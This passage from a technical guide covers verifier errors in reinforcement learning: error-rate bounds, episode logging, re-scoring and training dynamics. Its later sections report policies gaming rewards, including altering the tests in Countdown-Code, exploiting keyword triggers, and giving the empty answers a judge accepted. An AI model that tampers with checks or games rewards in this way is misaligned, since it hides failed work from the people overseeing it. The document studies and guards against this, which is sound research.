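Only wrong outputs count towards $n$. If the policy gets 70% of its answers right, the developer needs about 1,000 random outputs to find 300 wrong ones. Edited answers and trivial outputs don't count, since they aren't a random sample of what the policy writes. If the verifier accepts 3 of the 300 wrong outputs, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

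Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be too high. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 512 scored rollouts per step. If half of them were wrong, a verifier with that rate would reward two or three wrong rollouts per step, and the policy could learn from them over thousands of steps.

### Why more prompts help more than more rollouts

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, but rollouts for the same prompt often have similar answers and trigger the same verifier bug. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56) between verifier errors within groups of eight rollouts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three sets of mathematics problems. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

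A standard formula from survey sampling converts $n$ correlated outputs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation. Eight rollouts for each of 100 prompts give 800 outputs, which carry about as much information as 170 independent ones (800/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). The table shows other ways to divide 800 wrong outputs among prompts, assuming the verifier accepts none of them and the correlation stays at 0.53. The bounds are approximate because the formula is designed for averages, not for counts of zero.

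| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Equivalent independent outputs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.4% |
| 400 | 2 | 523 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 309 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 8 | 170 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 16 | 89 | 3.3% |

At this correlation, rollouts from one prompt, however many there are, provide no more information than about 1.9 (1/0.53) independent outputs. A developer with time to label 800 outputs should therefore take one from each of 800 prompts.

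Xin warns that shared prompt difficulty may explain some of the correlation. If a verifier makes many errors on hard prompts and few on easy ones, errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It also calculates the correlation from rule-based verdicts, not human labels, so it may count some of the model's own mistakes as verifier errors. The figure of 0.53 is therefore only a rough estimate. The advice to sample more prompts still holds, because clustered errors make extra rollouts per prompt less informative, whatever causes the clustering.

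### Release checklist

| Before training | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | All pass by the same route as a rollout |
| Edited answers | All get the expected reward and parse status |
| Empty, copied and other trivial outputs | None earns a reward |
| Constant answers | The developer has recorded the best score and considers it low enough |
| Two verifiers | Somebody has read and explained every disagreement |
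| Hand-labelled rollouts | Both error rates are acceptable, including their upper bounds |
| Missing verdicts | They are rare, and their causes are known |
| Version | The code, settings, library versions and test cases are saved together |

Any change to the prompt, the token limit, the verifier or one of its libraries is a reason to repeat the tests. The automated tests can run every time the code changes.

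A test result can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed, because training changes the policy's outputs. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a strange format that the starting policy uses in one output out of 10,000. A random sample of 300 outputs has only a 3% chance of including it. Once the format earns a reward, the policy may use it much more often, and the original error rate would then no longer apply.

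Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from verifiers that judge answers without a reference. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers these verifiers rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in verifiers with reference answers as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The developer can reuse the automatic tests but has to label a new sample by hand.

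## Logging episodes so that every reward can be recomputed

The log should contain enough for someone to rerun the verifier on the same output and get the same reward, without running the policy. To compare the verifier's errors at the start and end of training, a developer needs the policy's outputs from both points as well as the rewards.

### What to record

| Fields | What they make possible |
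|---|---|
| Run, task and rollout numbers | Matching an output with its reference answer and its group |
| Exact prompt | Checking whether the prompt stated the rule that the output broke |
| Raw output and stop reason | Trying another parser, and telling finished outputs from truncated ones |
| Token numbers and log-probabilities | Recomputing the update as well as the reward |
| Tool calls and responses | Checking required steps, and telling the policy's mistakes from a tool's |
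| Parse status and extracted answer | Separating format failures from wrong mathematics |
| Reference answer | Finding every reward that a wrong answer key affected |
| Each part of the reward | Trying other weights |
| Verifier version and settings | Repeating the verdict |
| Model checkpoint, sampling settings and seeds | Tracking errors over training, and trying to repeat the output |
| Timings and errors | Separating timeouts and crashes from wrong answers |

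Here is a full record for one rollout that solved the dice problem. `[end of reasoning]` stands for the model's closing tag, and the token numbers, log-probabilities and hashes are invented and shortened.

```
{
  "run": "dice-07", "step": 120, "task": 1, "rollout": 3, "attempt": 1,
  "prompt": "Ana rolls two fair six-sided dice. What is the probability that the product of the two numbers is even? Give the exact value as one number between 0 and 1, written as a fraction or a decimal, without a percent sign. Put it in \\boxed{}. If you use more than one box, they must all contain the same text.",
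  "prompt_tokens": [2127, 64, 20710, ...],
  "output": "Nine of the 36 pairs are odd times odd. [end of reasoning] The answer is \\boxed{27/36}.",
  "output_tokens": [37603, 315, 279, ...],
  "output_logprobs": [-0.41, -0.02, -0.003, ...],
  "tool_calls": [], "tool_responses": [],
  "stop_reason": "finished",
  "parse_status": "parsed",
  "extracted_answer": "27/36",
  "reference_answer": "3/4", "answer_type": "exact number",
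  "comparison": "equal",
  "reward_parts": {"correct": 1, "tampering": 0}, "reward": 1,
  "verifier": {"version": "1.4.0", "commit": "9f2c1ab", "image": "sha256:71d0...",
               "settings": {"parser": "strict", "time_limit_s": 5}},
  "policy": {"checkpoint": "step-119", "sha256": "c80e..."},
  "sampling": {"temperature": 1.0, "top_p": 1.0, "max_tokens": 4096, "seed": 3},
  "seconds": {"generation": 6.2, "scoring": 0.004},
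  "error": null
}
```

The log should keep the model's full output, not just the extracted answer, so that people can later check what another parser would have extracted. If the software retries a crashed rollout, the log should keep both attempts and mark the one that training used. The log also has to be stored outside the agent's sandbox, because otherwise the policy could read the reference answers or edit the records of its own episodes.

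Storage space is rarely a good reason to log less. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 5.3 million rollouts. If each rollout had 5,000 tokens, and the text, token ID and log-probability each took 4 bytes per token, the logs would take up about 320 gigabytes before compression.

### Re-scoring stored rollouts

NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's library of training environments, has a command that re-scores old outputs after a developer changes a grading rule. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* explains that this is useful because running the model takes much more compute than calculating the reward.

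Gym saves two files that the command needs. One has the model's responses and their rewards. The other has the inputs that the verifier needs for each task, such as the expected answer. The command then works as follows:

1. It starts the verifier with the new settings.
2. It loads both files and joins the rows that have the same task number and rollout number.
3. It checks whether the verifier supports re-scoring.
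4. It sends each joined row to the verifier, without calling the policy.
5. It writes the new rewards and averages to separate files.

The command needs both files because many of Gym's verifiers don't copy their inputs into the results. For the dice problem, the first file might contain the output `\boxed{27/36}` and a reward of 1, but only the second file contains the reference answer, 3/4. The command joins the files by number because if it joined them by line order, one missing row would pair every later output with the wrong question.

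When the verifier is a language model judge, re-scoring calls the judge again. Gym can also repeat only the judge calls that failed in the original run, which recovers missing rewards without new rollouts. The judge's settings then have to match the original ones, or the average reward will combine scores made under different settings.

A sensible first test is to re-score a run without changing anything. Every new reward should equal the stored one, and any difference means the reward depends on something the log doesn't contain.

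### Stateless and stateful verifiers

A verifier is stateless if its verdict depends only on the data it receives and its own settings, as with the dice verifier. A verifier that checks a live project tracker to see whether an agent opened the right issue is stateful. By the time somebody re-scores the rollout, the tracker may be empty, so an agent that did everything right would get 0. If the tracker contains an issue from another rollout, an agent that did nothing could get 1.

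In Gym, each verifier has one of three modes: stateless, unsupported or unknown. The default is unknown, and Gym re-scores only with stateless verifiers. A developer can override this restriction, but Gym then adds `unsafe_` to the output file's name. The mode is only the developer's declaration, which is another reason to try re-scoring without changes.

A developer can often make a stateful check stateless by saving the tracker's contents before and after the episode and having the verifier compare the two copies. The developer has to save each copy before the state it records is lost. In Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, the reward function reads the reward from a live environment object after the episode, before the next reset. In one of the guide's examples, the word game Wordle runs on a remote server,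 and a developer would need the hidden word as well as the policy's guesses to recompute the reward.

### What a file hash adds

Gym can import episodes that another agent program recorded, using a list that links each file to its task and rollout numbers. The list can also include each file's expected SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes its hash, so Gym rejects a file whose hash doesn't match the expected one. If the expected hash is missing, Gym prints a warning and records the hash of the file it read.

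Separate hashes don't show that two files belong together. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested this with agents that cite sources for their answers, by attaching genuine claims to records they didn't come from. Storing the citation beside an independent log exposed 18% of these swaps, and adding a shared run number raised this to only 23%. Using one hash to cover the claim, its source and the log together exposed 99%. For the dice problem, one hash should therefore cover the prompt, output, reference answer and verifier version.

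A hash also can't show that the original record was true. Hu and colleagues assume that the program writing the log is trustworthy. If it recorded a tool's response wrongly, the hash would still match the wrong record. Stored records are still convenient, because in their timings checking one took 1.31 milliseconds, while running the episode again took 16.88 seconds.

### The same rollouts under two parsers

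NVIDIA's examples include re-scoring multiple-choice answers with a strict and a lenient grading mode. The table shows eight rollouts on the dice problem, re-scored with a strict and a lenient parser. The strict parser follows the output contract. The lenient one takes the last box, or the last number if there is no box. Both accept only fractions and decimals.

| Rollout | End of the output | Strict parse status | Strict reward | Lenient reward |
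|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `\boxed{3/4}` | parsed | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | `\boxed{27/36}` | parsed | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "The answer is 3/4." | no marker | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "It is 1/4, not 3/4." | no marker | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | `\boxed{1/2}`, then "No, `\boxed{3/4}`" | conflicting answers | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | `\boxed{1/4}` | parsed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | `\boxed{75%}` | malformed | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | `\boxed{1/2}` | parsed | 0 | 0 |

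The average reward rises from 25% to 62.5%, but not all three changed rows are clear improvements. Rollout 2 solved the problem but left out the box. Rollout 3 got it wrong, so its new reward is a false positive. Rollout 4 corrected itself, and whether it deserves a reward depends on the developer's policy on corrections. The comparison also misses an error in rollout 6, where both parsers reject a correct value, so the row doesn't appear among the differences.

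Rollouts whose rewards did not change still get new advantages, because each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Rollout 0 drops from +1.73 to +0.77, and rollout 5 drops from −0.58 to −1.29. These advantages can't be recomputed from a log that keeps only successful rollouts.

With 100,000 rollouts, the developer can select the rows whose rewards changed, group them by parse status and read a sample from each group. This lenient parser accepts everything the strict one does, so a change from 1 to 0 would indicate a bug.

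Re-scoring can't show how training would have gone with the lenient parser, because the policy would have received different updates and produced different outputs, perhaps many more like rollout 3's.

### Why a verdict might not repeat

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit under load | A correct program needs 4 seconds on an idle machine and 7 on a busy one, with a limit of 5 | Log the limit and the time taken, and repeat timeouts on an idle machine |
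| Changed library | An update to math-verify changes which answers it can read | Save the whole software image and log its hash |
| Live service | A web page changes, or a company updates the judge model | Save the service's response, and use a fixed model version |
| Random tests | Each run tests the dice function on new numbers of sides | Save the test inputs, or the seed and the generator's version |
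| Unsaved environment state | The project tracker resets after the episode | Save its contents before and after |

NVIDIA treats time limits as verifier settings, though they are easy to overlook because they look like a property of the machine. One of its examples re-scores database queries after changing the execution limit to 60 seconds. Re-scoring this way shows a developer how many rewards of 0 came from the limit.

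Saving a judge's response lets the developer recompute the original reward, but the judge may still score the same output differently on another call. To measure how often this happens, the developer has to call the judge again on the same outputs.

### Repeating a generation

A seed alone doesn't guarantee that the policy will repeat an output. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_gym.rollout_collection* has an option that gives each rollout a seed equal to its rollout number. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice among tokens, but not small numerical differences in their probabilities. These differences remain at temperature 0, where NVIDIA's *Rollout Collection* warns that outputs can still vary.

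These differences come from rounding. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, and the inference software may group them differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. A tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, after which the rest of the text may diverge. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab with identifying batch size as the main cause.

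In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with SGLang, a widely used inference program. They ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems at three levels of server load, with the models always choosing the most probable token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. Overall accuracy barely changed, so someone looking only at the benchmark score wouldn't notice these changes.

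Inference programs can prevent this by always grouping the additions the same way, but that slows them down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the whole server's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, checks it with a fixed calculation and rewrites the parts that differ. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch by padding it, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the fixed-calculation approach.

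Detent keeps the faster calculations but stops the rest of the batch from affecting which one the software uses. In its developers' tests, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary inference, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With fixed seeds, all 512 test rollouts repeated exactly on each of three models. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded rollouts changed whenever another request in the batch used a different sampling method. Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of model, hardware setup and settings, so the log would have to record all three.

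A developer who only wants to audit rewards needs only the stored output. Exact repetition is more useful for training. The inference program that generates a rollout and the training program that updates the policy can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical parameters. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this training–inference mismatch. It affects GRPO because the probability ratio in each update should reflect changes in the policy, not differences between the two programs.

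Xin, Feng and colleagues found that an ordinary setup reproduced the exact log-probability of only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. They then tried a training recipe already known to collapse. With the ordinary setup, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent, the two programs agreed exactly, and the reward reached 0.843 by step 600. Each setup was run once, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so this is weak evidence about training in general. The results are still a good reason to log the inference program's own log-probabilities, since recalculating them later may give different values.

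### The same text as different tokens

The log needs token IDs because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as `H` and `AVING`. If the log contains only text, the training software has to tokenize it again and may get `HAV` and `ING`. The verifier would give the same reward, but the update would apply to tokens that the policy never generated.

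This happens most often with agents, because the software has to turn tokens into text to find a tool call. It may then rebuild the call with different spacing before the next turn. Some tool-call parsers also repair broken JSON, so a log of parsed calls can hide the policy's mistakes. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of the prompt and the output along with the text.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends keeping the sampled tokens in one growing list and never converting them to text and back. When a tool responds, the software tokenises only the response and adds it to the list. This requires a chat template (the rule that turns messages into the model's input) that leaves earlier text unchanged when it adds a tool response. Templates for 18 of the 19 model families tested already met this condition, and the other, Qwen3's, needed a one-line change. LMSYS (2026)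 describes how the training framework Miles applies the same principle, known as token-in, token-out.

The list is not enough when an agent shortens its own history, for example by replacing 20 turns with a summary. The next prompt no longer extends the earlier text, so the log should store the exact prompt tokens for every model call. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such edit as prompt and training only on what follows, which may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

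### How current libraries record episodes

| Library | What it records | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's verifiers | Prompt, output, reward, metrics, timing and truncation, plus library and environment versions for each run | The reference answer, error, stop condition and token-level record are optional |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Gym | Responses and rewards in one file, verifier inputs in another, failures in a third | Re-scoring needs the first two files and a stateless verifier |
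| Hugging Face's TRL with OpenEnv | Token numbers, log-probabilities and reward in the guide's custom rollout function | The reward may depend on an environment that resets |
| Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning | A record of each model call, including token numbers, in a central store | The inference program has to return token numbers |

If a developer using Prime Intellect's library gives a reward function a weight of 0, the library records the function's result without adding it to the reward. This is a convenient way to log a lenient parser's result beside the strict parser's. The recorded results must be numbers, so a parse status such as "no marker" needs a separate field.

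The library's newer interface puts everything in one object called a trace. According to Prime Intellect, a trace stores each message once and links it to the one before, which avoids saving the whole conversation again at every turn. It also keeps a separate record of each model call's sampling settings, finish reason, timing and any error. The documentation covers re-scoring saved runs.

With any of these formats, you still need to check what a particular environment saves. The simplest test is to copy the files from one finished rollout to another machine and try to recompute the reward there.

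### What to report

Gupta and Joshi say that papers on RLVR rarely describe the verifier in enough detail for anyone to reproduce its errors, and they propose a list of items to report. The last column shows how much an episode log helps with each item.

| Subject | Items to report | Help from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage, and separately the program that grades the final evaluation | Supplies the training verifier's details |
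| Verifier errors | Both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, whether errors are random or follow a pattern, and the results of attacks on any model used as a judge | Supplies outputs for people to label |
| Training | Oracle reward beside the training reward, final and best checkpoints, success in one attempt and in several, and variation between seeds | Allows re-scoring with a better verifier |
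| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, newer benchmarks, and results by problem and category | Little, because most of this needs new runs |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with the true answer | Allows re-scoring once true answers are available |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers, and published verdicts and code | Supplies the verdicts |

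The log needs a separate entry for the evaluation grader because papers that used different graders have reported different scores for the same training method. Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's token choices are, as a sign of healthy training.

Published verdicts are most useful when the raw outputs and reference answers come with them, because other researchers can then re-score the rollouts with their own verifier. However, published answers may end up in the training data of later models, so a developer who wants to keep using the same questions as a test may have to hold some of them back.

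## What wrong verdicts do to training

Some wrong verdicts only slow training, while others can make the policy worse at the task than it was before. Whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce matters more to the outcome than the verifier's error rate.

### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose the dice verifier makes mistakes at random. It rewards a wrong answer with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. A correct rollout then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

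$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

For rewards of 0 or 1, Youden's index, $J$, is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and rewards 10% of wrong ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.1, and $J$ is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, so only this difference pushes the policy towards correct answers. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the push is 70% as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier. The push disappears when $J$ is 0, because correct and wrong answers then earn the same on average, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more.

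Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, complicates this, because random errors also change $\sigma$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is calculated from the rewards with errors included. The table applies this formula to three verifiers, assuming large groups.

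| Verifier | J | 10% of rollouts correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rejects 30% of correct answers | 0.7 | 2.74 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Rewards 30% of wrong answers | 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 2.74 |

At the same rate, false positives do more damage than false negatives on hard prompts and less on easy ones. If 10 out of 100 rollouts are correct, a verifier that rewards 30% of wrong answers gives 27 undeserved rewards and 10 deserved ones.

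Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as $J$ is above 0. In their theoretical model of training, accuracy still eventually reaches 100%, though with $J = 0.5$ this takes roughly twice as many steps. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with random errors added to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

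Real training runs, however, stop long before they reach that eventual outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$ the model in this experiment scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean training. This order fits the left-hand column of the table, since the model solved few of the tasks. More training might not close the gap. If the training objective penalizes moving away from the original model, the theory predicts that accuracy will settle at a level that depends on $J$.

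### How much random error a policy can tolerate

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. It inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups, making a new random choice each time a problem came up. Without inversion, the average validation score reached 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of groups changed the score by less than 1 point, inverting 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and inverting 30% lowered it by 2.0. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

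Inverting every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. In the dice group with three correct rollouts, the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 become −1.29 and +0.77. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage of a correct rollout is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29, or about +0.77. This is 60% of its value without inversions, but it is still positive, so the update points in the right direction on average.

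Inverting single rollouts seems to do more harm than inverting whole groups, because it mixes up the order within a group. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.864 with 10% of rollouts inverted, 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted and 0.900 with clean rewards. GLM4-9B showed the same pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The tolerance for inverted groups is also less certain than it looks. With 20% of groups inverted, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. Other models may tolerate less. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% after clean training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4,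 a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they redraw the errors at random each epoch. A wrong program that earns a reward in one epoch will probably fail in the next, so the errors average out, but a real verifier with a bug rewards the same wrong program every time.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on the model's output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and to put the answer in a box. A program can check every answer to these problems exactly. They trained each model for 500 steps with the DAPO algorithm, sampling four rollouts for each of 64 new problems at every step. With an exact verifier, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to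 about 0.9.

The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. They also calculated the oracle reward, which is the reward an exact verifier would have given, but did not train on it. This let them see what the policy was really learning. They describe three harmful outcomes:

- **Delay:** the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends near the level of clean training.
- **Plateau:** it rises, then levels off too low.
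- **Collapse:** it falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use the LaTeX marker `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
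| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delay" is too mild a word for OLMo's result of 80.0%, which was still 13.5 points below clean training when the run ended. Still, both models could do most of the sums after training with random errors or systematic false negatives, while systematic false positives did much more damage.

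A policy can often avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, no change in how the policy writes will earn a reward on them.

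When a verifier systematically accepts an error, training does not discourage the policy from making it. The two keywords led to different outcomes because each came with a different way of answering. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then usually worked through the sum as before. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. It could not run the code, so the number was usually wrong. For the sum above, one such output gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

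At the start of training, an ordinary attempt earned a reward about one time in five, while an output containing the keyword always did. The model could therefore easily raise its reward by producing the keyword more often, whether or not it still did the arithmetic correctly.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

A verifier's error rate measured before training describes the untrained policy's outputs. Training changes how often the policy writes outputs that trigger the error. For example, the verifier that accepted any answer close to the true value was soon rewarding almost every wrong answer.

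A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearby answers and made it accept only those on one side of the true value. The modified verifier rewarded strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

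$J$ would not have predicted the collapse either. The keyword verifiers never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ could fall to 0 but no lower. Under the theory for random errors, learning should have stalled at worst. That theory assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to earn a reward, but these verifiers rewarded one kind of wrong answer more often than others.

Egashira and colleagues found that two properties of a trigger mattered most. One is how often the policy already produces it. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether outputs containing the trigger are better or worse than average when an exact verifier scores them:

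$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would have under the exact verifier. Suppose two of the eight dice rollouts contain a certain phrase. If one is correct and the other wrong, the phrase has a conditional advantage of (1.29 − 0.77)/2, or +0.26. If both are wrong, its conditional advantage is −0.77.

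To test this, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. They trained one model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
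| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning until almost every output earned a reward and learning stalled. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and the policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it, and training went almost as well as with an exact verifier.

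The same bug can therefore harm one model and not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that ruined the other two models made no errors on its outputs. The harm also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, the policy no longer exploited the bug.

The results held across three random seeds, and broadly held with three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The main weakness is that all the experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers had planted. A real verifier may have several bugs at once, and researchers won't know in advance what they are.

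### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in the original MBPP tests. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one set using the original tests and the other using only the additional tests. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds. Zhang also preregistered the hypotheses and method of analysis for the main comparisons.

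The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But when Zhang scored both sets of models on held-out tasks with the additional tests, the models trained on the better tests were only 0.2 points ahead. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. These results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. The differences for two other small models were within the same margin.

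Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the additional tests, and found that about 48% had real bugs, not just technicalities. Among programs from the other two models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs stayed level from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, which Zhang interprets as the verifier selecting mistakes that the model was already making. The programs looked like real attempts with bugs, and they shared no trick that would have worked on other tasks.

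The study covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises, and Zhang doesn't claim that the results apply beyond them. Training on the original tests may also have reduced improvement on the held-out tasks whose original tests were weakest. One model showed this effect, but the other two did not clearly show it.

### When the policy can change the tests

Gupta and Joshi describe Countdown-Code, an environment by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy can earn a reward by doing the task or by altering the program that tests its work. During reinforcement learning, two of eight models learned to alter the tests, and their true reward levelled off.

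The result was worse when the models had already seen examples of tampering. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which involved tampering. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to tamper within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Tampering peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, rarely or never tampered. Selecting the recorded solutions by true reward instead of the verifier's reward removed the inherited behaviour.

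A language model used as a judge can also have a flaw that the policy can exploit on every problem. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the policy learned to give them within about 170 steps.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the kind of error explain much of the disagreement. Random errors average out over many updates. Zhang's weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, but each program earned reward on only one task. Altering the tests or submitting an empty answer works on every task, so each success makes the policy more likely to try it on the next one.

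Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea directly in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a tiny model on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong number, but always kept one per question. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong.

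| Questions that accept the same wrong number | Rewarded answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

All the questions update the same parameters, so accepting a wrong number on one question makes the model more likely to write it on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. The effect disappeared when each question had its own parameters.

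Suppose a bug makes a verifier accept 1/2 as the answer to the dice problem. If the bug affects only that problem, many other probability questions will still discourage the policy from guessing 1/2. If the bug affects every probability question, they will all encourage that guess.

Zhang's results fit this explanation, since a buggy program for one exercise would rarely pass the tests for another. But Li and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis about larger models, and their results were uneven. When all 64 questions shared a wrong number, the percentage of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, this percentage rose in all ten runs.

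Arunkumar and colleagues add evidence that the direction of an error matters. In their experiments on explaining access-control decisions, training with an exact verifier raised the true reward from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, while training with one that ignored irrelevant features lowered it to 0.667. Another verifier with a similar flaw gave a score of 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692. Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the learning signal. A verifier that couldn't distinguish closely related features did little damage, apparently because it still ranked most explanations in the right order.

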